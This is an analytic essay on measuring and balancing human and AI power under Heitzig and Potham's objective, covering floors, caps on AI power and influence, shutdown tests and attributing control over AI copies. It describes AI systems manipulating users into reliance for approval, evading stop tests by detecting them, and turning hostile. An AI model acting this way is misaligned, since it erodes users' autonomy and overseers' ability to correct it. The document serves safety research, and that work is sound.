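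P satisfies the condition about copying, because doubling the population lowers every score by one bit. At any fixed ξ, it must therefore let small gains add up. When ξ is 1, if 580 people start with 3 bits and each gains a hundredth of a bit, or 0.7% more goals, their gains together outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. A floor for each person is a good addition to P because it blocks that trade without making the result above the floor depend only on the weakest person.

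### What a right adds

Heitzig and Potham defend this protection by invoking minimal individual rights, for which they cite the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. Pattanaik (1996) credits Amartya Sen with the first formal account of such rights in social choice theory. On Sen's account, a person has a right if their preference determines how society ranks at least one pair of outcomes, such as two states that differ only in what that person reads. Sen showed that giving even two people one right each can conflict with the principle that an outcome everybody prefers is better.

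Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, treat rights as part of the rules of a game. The rules determine which moves each person can make, and society evaluates outcomes together with the procedure that produced them.

P fits this idea only loosely. It depends only on how many bits each person has, so it treats a choice someone holds by right the same as one an AI system grants them each morning. It also doesn't matter which choice a person keeps. Someone who may no longer choose their religion but can choose between two lunches still has 1 bit. A right normally holds however many people would benefit from violating it, whereas P stops protecting a person once a definite number of others would benefit. Steep weights protect a minimum quantity of choice, so a designer who wants to protect particular choices has to name them in the objective.

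### How high should a floor be?

A floor of 1 bit would guarantee only one choice between two things. Sufficiency theories can be used to argue for a higher floor, but they leave its level open. Alcantud and colleagues say that how plausible such a view is depends on how one interprets "good enough". They also observe that governments already reason this way. In 1973, the US Supreme Court in effect allowed unequal school funding while acknowledging the importance of an adequate education for every pupil.

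An earlier version of the paper by Alcantud and colleagues defines the threshold as a good enough chance of success. This is close to what Heitzig and Potham measure for a single goal, so a floor could be set on particular goals instead of total bits. A designer might require that everyone have at least a 95% chance of getting enough food, leaving their town and seeing a doctor. Proponents of the capability approach, who judge a society by what people are able to do and be, have written lists of this kind.

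A list prevents the system from making up for hunger with more brands of soup. It also makes it harder to meet the floor by splitting one goal into several near-copies. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are hard to compile and the AI system would have to understand what the items mean. This is a fair objection to using a list as the whole objective, but a weaker one to a short list of minimums, which can be useful without being complete.

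*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests another item for the list, meaningful human agency, which it describes as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this ability without supervising every action. A floor on ordinary options would not cover it, and measuring each individual's power in bits would hardly capture it, because one person seldom decides such questions alone.

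Higher floors protect more but are more likely to be out of reach. Sen (2004) notes that critics of newer human rights focus on whether they are feasible and on their dependence on institutions that may not exist. Long and Martinet (2016) treat minimal rights as constraints that must hold for every generation, but set their levels by weighing how much welfare each guarantee would sacrifice. For an AI system, it would be safer for people to do that weighing in advance, because a floor the system could lower whenever the sacrifice seemed too large would not really be a guarantee.

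### Uncertain measurements and hard limits

Nobody can observe a person's power directly, so a system has to estimate it. Suppose the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half a bit, and the floor is 3 bits, or eight goals. To be 95% sure that nobody is below the floor, the system has to aim for about 4.3 bits per person with ten people, 5.7 with a million, and 6.4, or about 84 goals, with 8 billion.

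A similar problem arises in ethics when a rule allows acts that each carry a small risk of wronging someone, because many such acts together may be almost certain to wrong someone. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the limit protects individual persons, so it should apply to the risk each person faces and not to the group. A target of 4 bits gives each person about a 98% chance of being above the floor, whatever the size of the population. But if a million people are all at that target, about 23,000 of them are actually below the floor.

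Treating a breach as infinitely bad doesn't help, because every action carries some risk of a breach. The system would choose only by that risk and ignore everything else people might gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things expected utility theory may struggle to accommodate.

Errors also stop being random once a system uses the estimates to choose actions. If many actions would serve its other aims but only some appear to keep everyone above the floor, the actions that pass will include those whose estimates are too optimistic, even if the system doesn't intend this. A designer can reduce the problem by having someone else make the estimates, using data the system cannot influence, and by checking afterwards what people could actually do.

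A penalty that grows as someone approaches the floor avoids a sudden jump between 3.01 bits and 2.99, so small errors matter less. But the penalty for falling below the floor is also finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

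## Counting the power that AI systems hold

Heitzig and Potham aim to manage the balance of power between humans and AI systems as well as among humans. They combine everyone's present power into P before adding it up over time, partly so that people can reason about "humanity-vs-AI power balances". But their formulas include only human power, so a designer who wants to count AI-held power has to decide how to measure it, whether an increase is good or bad, and whose power it is.

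### The AI system as an eleventh member

The simplest change is to add the AI system to the list of people. In the ten-person example, with the inequality aversion parameter ξ at 1, the system's 30 bits add about a billionth to the sum of reciprocals, so P falls by about a billionth of a bit. If the system then grew to 60 bits, P would rise by about the same amount. This follows from axiom P4, under which adding an all-powerful member does not change P.

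A weak AI system would affect P far more. One with zero bits would add 1 to the sum, nearly as much as the nine weaker people together, and lower P from −0.17 to −1.09. Giving this system its first bit would lower the sum eight times as much as giving one of the nine a fourth bit. So an objective meant to keep AI systems from accumulating power would favour giving power to a powerless AI system over giving it to any of the people.

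Changing the weights would not solve this, because any monotone formula would count every member's gains as improvements, including the AI system's. Monotonicity protects people from levelling down, but it is the wrong property for a member whose power is considered dangerous. A measure of the gap between the strongest and weakest members does register the AI system, because the gap widens from 17 bits to 27, but it would also give a perfect score if all eleven members had 1 bit each.

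### The human share

A designer could instead maximise the human share of total power. People hold 47 of the 77 bits at the start, or 61%.

| State | Each of the nine | Tenth person | AI system | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | 61.0% |
| AI system cut | 3 bits | 20 bits | 3 bits | 94.0% |
| AI system and tenth person cut | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 90.9% |
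| All eleven cut to 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 90.9% |
| AI system cut, people nearly powerless | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 3 bits | 62.5% |
| Everyone's bits double, the AI system's slightly more | 6 bits | 40 bits | 61 bits | 60.6% |

The share rises whenever people lose a smaller proportion of their bits than the AI system does, so levelling down can again raise it. Cutting both the AI system and the tenth person to 3 bits raises the share from 61% to 91%, though nobody gains anything. Even leaving every person with half a bit raises the share if the AI system drops to 3 bits at the same time.

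If the system could weaken itself without hurting anyone, it would prefer to, because a human loss on its own lowers the share. The problem arises when the system can't lose power without people losing power too. For example, the tenth person might own the data centre the system runs on, or most people's power might depend on the system's help.

The last row is just as awkward. Each of the nine goes from eight goals to 64, but a system maximising the share would refuse the change because its own power slightly more than doubles. Bales points out that one party can gain power to do things without taking any from others, which is a reason to think the refusal is wrong.

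Counting goals instead of bits doesn't help. The human share then starts at about 0.1%, and the tenth person holds nearly all of it. Raising each of the other nine people from eight goals to a thousand would barely change the human share, so the designer would also lose the aversion to inequality.

### Penalties and caps

A penalty puts a fixed price on AI-held power:

score = P − μ × (the AI system's bits)

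The earlier choice between two kinds of research shows how to set μ. The kind that mostly benefited the AI system gave people 0.1 bits per round, only 0.01 more than the kind they could follow, but gave the system an extra bit. Any μ above 0.01 therefore makes the system choose the research people can follow. As long as μ is below 0.1, the system will still do the research that mostly benefits it if no other kind is available.

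Unfortunately, P gives the strongest person so little weight that even this small penalty can lead the system to level down. At μ = 0.01, cutting the AI system's power from 30 bits to 3 raises the score by 0.27, while cutting the tenth person's power from 20 bits to 3 lowers it by 0.152. If the system can only make both cuts or neither, it will make both. Only a μ below about 0.0056 would prevent this, which is too low to affect the choice of research.

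A cap is safer in this respect. If the AI system already meets the cap, it gains nothing by becoming weaker, so a reduction in its own power can't compensate for a loss to people. If the system is designed to help people further, a cap of 30 bits would also push it towards increasing what they can do themselves. But a system above the cap has to get below it however much that harms people, which is a reason to set the cap before the system grows. The cap also blocks useful help. For example, the system couldn't cure a disease if the only way to do so took 31 bits.

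The choice of cap also affects the AI system's incentives. If the system may have as much power as the strongest person, it can raise its own cap by strengthening that person. Setting the cap at, say, 10 bits above the weakest person's power gives the system a reason to help the weakest. However, if one person were in a permanent coma, the cap would then stay at 10 bits for good.

Bits may also be the wrong unit. An AI system that can only switch off the electricity supply for good has two options, to do it or not, and therefore 1 bit of power. It would fall under almost any cap, even though it could take away most of everyone's power. For this reason, Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* for measuring human and AI power differently. Human power is what a person can still secure, while AI power is how far the system can move the world from the course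 it would otherwise have taken, so the capacity to destroy counts in full.

### Capping influence instead of capability

In Oberman's model, an AI system can only give advice. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The system's influence is the share of rounds in which the person follows its advice. Influence limits how much the system can change the course of the world in a single step, so capping influence also caps this kind of AI-held power.

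An AI system's influence over a user can grow during use. In Oberman's numerical example, the user rates every answer, and gives higher ratings the more they already rely on the system. The system can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant. The less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 points and removes 1% of the user's remaining independence. If the system discounts the future by 5% per round, the best strategy for gaining approval is to build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, by which point the user follows about 47% of the advice.

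A check at launch would find no influence and so would miss the eventual loss. Oberman proves that no such check can guarantee a useful limit on that loss if it ignores how long the relationship will last.

Ending the relationship early works better. If the system's memory of the user and the user's reliance on it both reset each session, the system has no incentive to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. Resetting this early removes the incentive but doesn't limit how much influence a system could gain within a session, for instance over a user who trusts it from the start.

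An enforced cap on influence limits the damage. The person's loss, as a proportion of the most they could lose, is at most the cap divided by the discount rate. To guarantee that a person loses no more than 20% of that maximum at a 5% discount rate, the cap has to be 1%, and hardly anyone would pay for advice they could follow only once in a hundred times. The actual loss can be far below this bound, since in Oberman's simplest example it equals the influence itself. Even so, a cap restricts helpful influence as much as harmful influence, as Oberman acknowledges.

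Neither a cap nor a reset restores what people have already lost to earlier advice. A cap also has to come from outside the relationship. Oberman points out that the people who run an institution enforcing such a cap also use AI systems, so their own dependence could weaken it.

### Power that people would keep without the system

Another approach counts only the human power that would remain if the AI system stopped working or turned against people, so it doesn't require measuring the system's own power. In the earlier example, the person who could attain 1,024 goals with help but only eight alone would have 3 bits of power instead of 10.

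Heitzig and Potham describe two optional additions to their model that go partway towards this. In the first, the AI system plans as if it might fail at any step, temporarily or permanently, and then do nothing. They suggest a failure rate higher than the system's discount rate. The table shows how this would change the value of the help in the example if the system discounts the future by 1% per step, failure is permanent, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. The right-hand column gives the amount of permanent, independent power that would score the same as 10 bits with help and 3 without.

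| Assumed chance of failure per step | Equivalent permanent power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits |
| 0.01% | 8.8 bits |
| 0.1% | 6.4 bits |
| 1% | 4.0 bits |
| 2% | 3.6 bits |

At the suggested setting, the system would give someone tools worth 5 bits instead of continuing to provide a service worth 10. This small change to the model therefore makes a strong correction. But if a designer set the failure rate far above the real one, the system would withhold a lot of reliable help.

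The second addition covers corruption by having the system assume, at every step, a small chance that it will permanently turn into something that tries to minimise human power. The earlier example of the nine people and the vetoes shows that this is a different test. The table gives P for each arrangement, assuming a hostile system could use the vetoes but do no other harm.

| Who holds the vetoes | System behaves as predicted | System stops | System turns hostile |
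|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth person | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| The AI system | 1.83 | 1.83 | −3.17 |
| Nobody | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

A defunct system doesn't use its vetoes, so the first addition gives the AI system no reason to abolish them. The second does, because a corrupted system would block everything the nine tried to do. (If people needed the system's permission to act, a system that merely stopped would block them too. It matters what happens by default.)

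The appendix models corruption by reversing the sign of P in corrupted states and the sign of L when the system moves into one. This is flawed because L is minus a logarithm, so reversing its sign replaces the sum inside the logarithm with its reciprocal. With a 1% discount rate, a future in which a corrupted system held people at a constant level of power forever would count for one ten-thousandth of what the ordinary formula gives for the same level. A designer could avoid this by using the reversed signs only to predict what a corrupted system would do, and scoring the result with the ordinary formula.

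In the 2025 version of the measure, Heitzig and Potham use people's caution only to predict how those people will act. They then calculate people's chances of success from what the system actually plans to do, so the measure doesn't build in a worst case, although the caution makes it seem to.

The worst case affects the score only if it changes what people do. Suppose the system controls gates on eight roads, each leading to a different goal. A driver has a 1% chance of getting past a closed gate and no chance of reaching the goal by another road, so even a driver who expects every gate to be closed will take the right road. If the system plans to keep the gates open, the driver scores the full 3 bits, and a binding promise to keep them open would not raise the score.

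Oberman scores a person's power by the worst case, which is what they can guarantee whatever messages the system sends, using a plan that doesn't depend on those messages. Oberman links this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will, whether or not that person exercises it. Oberman also proves that what a person can guarantee never increases as the system's influence grows, provided the system can recommend anything the person could have done alone.

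A full worst case may be too strict for a system that can act as well as talk. A hostile system with 30 bits could perhaps leave all ten people with nothing, so P would be −3.32 however the people had shared their power beforehand. The score would then give the system no reason to prefer one arrangement over another unless the arrangement also limited its own power. Limited scenarios, such as "the system uses every veto it holds", are more useful for comparing options, but somebody has to choose them.

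Counting only the power people would keep if the system failed also gives no credit for help that depends on the system working. Suppose a system can either provide a service worth 7 bits or teach people skills worth 1 bit, which they keep. If only retained power counts, the system will teach. If retained and current power count equally, the service scores 3.5 and the teaching 1. Teaching scores higher only when retained power gets more than six sevenths of the weight, so choosing the weight amounts to judging how likely and how serious a failure would be.

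Retained power can also fall through disuse. Oberman gives the example of someone who follows an assistant's driving directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone. Neither a cap on influence nor a memory reset prevents this, because the person's own skill has faded. A designer therefore can't rely on a single measurement, taken before the system arrives, of what people can do alone.

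### Who can direct the system, and who can stop it

None of these approaches accounts for whose power it is. An AI system that has 30 bits of power and reliably follows one person's orders poses a different problem from a system that nobody can stop. One could therefore assign AI-held power to whoever can direct or withdraw it, and count the rest as the AI system's own.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the entity that sets the goals, which may be a person, a group or a machine, from the system that entity uses to achieve them. To be in control, the entity must be able to set and change the goals. Its system must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the system's parts must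 also be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal.

These requirements support the earlier point that owning an AI system is not the same as controlling it.

Suppose the AI system's 30 bits consist of 30 independent switches.

| Who controls the switches | Each of the nine | Tenth person | AI system's own | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth person | 3 bits | 50 bits | 0 | −0.17 |
| All ten, with three switches each | 6 bits | 23 bits | 0 | 2.83 |
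| Nobody but the AI system | 3 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | −0.17 |

This method shows a gap in power between people that the human share alone does not. When the tenth person controls the switches, people hold 100% of the power, but the gap between them grows from 17 bits to 47. P does not reflect that gap or the power the AI system holds in the last row. A designer who used this method would need to cap the AI system's own power and penalize the concentration of human power more strongly than P does.

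The power to stop a system is also much smaller than the power to direct it. A person who can only turn off all 30 switches together gains one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit, so crediting them with 30 bits would overstate their power. It seems better to record separately who can direct a system and who can stop it.

People can have the formal power to stop an AI system but be unable to use it in practice. If withdrawing the system would leave the nine with 1 bit each, they may never dare to do it. The measurement should therefore include a test of whether the system stops when told to, how long that takes and what people lose in the meantime. A system that detected the test might stop during it but not afterwards, so one successful test would be weak evidence that people can stop the system.

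Developers' written rules resemble this approach more than a cap. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, so the company keeps the power to stop the model but gives up some of the power to direct it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". The Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, has included human agency among five core values since October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI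 told models not to pursue self-preservation or accumulate resources as goals of their own, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar overall. These rules depend on judgements about legitimacy, which cannot be made by counting bits. They also leave each company able to stop its own widely used models, itself a considerable concentration of power.

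The remaining category is power that nobody can withdraw. Chin and colleagues warn that an AI system can make people lose control by disrupting what they are doing, without gaining control of anything itself. If a faulty system blocks a port and nobody can restart it, calling the lost capacity "AI-held" wrongly suggests that a rival now holds it. P should still fall because people have lost the power, but a cap on AI-held power would be the wrong remedy.

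### Copies and successors

Any method that counts AI systems needs a definition of a single system, and in a formula that definition makes a large difference to the result. Bales says in a footnote that it is unclear how to tell AI systems apart and count them, but sets the question aside because it doesn't affect the argument there.

If each copy counts as a member of the population, a thousand copies with zero bits of power each would add 1,000 to the sum that determines P, compared with 1.125 for the ten people. The AI system would then spend nearly all its effort empowering the copies, or delete them, since removing weak members raises P.

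The human share has a similar problem. Suppose someone runs a second copy of the AI system that can bring about the same billion outcomes with the same equipment. Adding its 30 bits cuts the human share from 61% to 44%, although the two copies together can do no more than one. If the second copy had its own equipment, the two might really have 60 bits between them.

A cap or penalty should therefore apply to what a group of AI systems could bring about together, which depends on whether they would cooperate. Bales lists some considerations, such as whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating with each other than with humans, and whether humans have anything to offer them. A cautious designer would treat copies of one model as a single party unless there was good evidence that they would act independently. Including successors in the group also closes the subagent loophole described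 earlier.

To count the power people would keep, a designer has to decide which AI systems to imagine switching off. A person may still have all 10 bits of power if one copy fails and another takes over at once, but they have only 3 if the same fault stops every copy. The test should remove all the systems that could plausibly fail or turn hostile for the same reason, which probably includes a successor trained by the original.

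Attribution by control handles copies most easily, because their number doesn't matter. If a person can stop all of them, that person has the power to withdraw them. If an AI system directs its own successor and no human can stop either, the power of both counts as AI power. The same should hold if only other AI systems can stop them. Bales notes that AI systems concerned about human flourishing might set up institutions to restrain other AI systems. That could protect people, but people would be relying on restraints they could not enforce.

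### AI systems with moral claims

The discussion so far treats AI-held power as important only for its effects on people, which may not always be right. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic's constitution raises the possibility that Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

If an AI system had interests of its own, counting it as a member of the population would no longer look like a mistake. A powerless system with a claim to some control over its own existence might deserve its first bit as much as a person would. But P would still not measure the danger from a system with 30 bits. Copying would also become a much harder problem, because a thousand copies could have a thousand claims, and whoever decided how many to make would determine how much weight people received.

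Maximising the human share of power would be hard to defend, since it would treat every loss to the AI system as a gain. Penalising each bit of the system's power has the same defect. A cap on its power is easier to justify. Societies limit the power of judges and presidents without denying that these people matter, and could limit a powerful AI system for the same reasons. The cap would also need a floor, so that the system kept whatever it was owed.

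The case for counting the power people would keep largely holds whatever an AI system's moral status, because people could still need protection from its failure or hostility. The tests might have to change if switching a system off harmed it. Moral status would matter most for attributing a system's power to whoever controls it. Someone who can direct or stop a being with moral claims has power over it, and the objections to dominating people could apply to that power too. It might then be right to let the system refuse some orders, while people kept a limited and accountable power to stop it.

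### Measuring disempowerment in use

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the closest thing to a large measurement of disempowerment in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the person to act against their own values. Among the severe cases, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, and it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

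In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the assistant's words unchanged. A few later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users gave feedback on, the proportion with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that a system rewarded for approval can gain by making people more reliant on it, although the ratings don't show that reliance caused the approval.

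However, Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's beliefs, judgements and actions remain their own, whereas human power in bits measures how many goals people could attain. They say that someone who gives up navigating by the stars and uses GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered. A count of the power people would keep without the technology would record a loss. Both answers are reasonable, because the first describes a person's situation while the technology works and the second describes it if the technology fails.

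Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations, so it could not track how a person's abilities changed. It did not estimate what Claude could bring about without its users.

*Gradual Disempowerment* called for research to distinguish AI systems that extend human abilities from those that displace human influence, and to look for thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It suggests that repeated measurements might detect disempowerment before its worst effects occur.

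Researchers could start small by giving the same people a fixed set of tasks every few months, once with an AI system and once without, and recording how many they complete. Rising scores with the system and falling scores without it would show growing dependence. Researchers would still need to test separately who can redirect or stop the system, because two people with identical scores may depend on systems that are controlled in very different ways.
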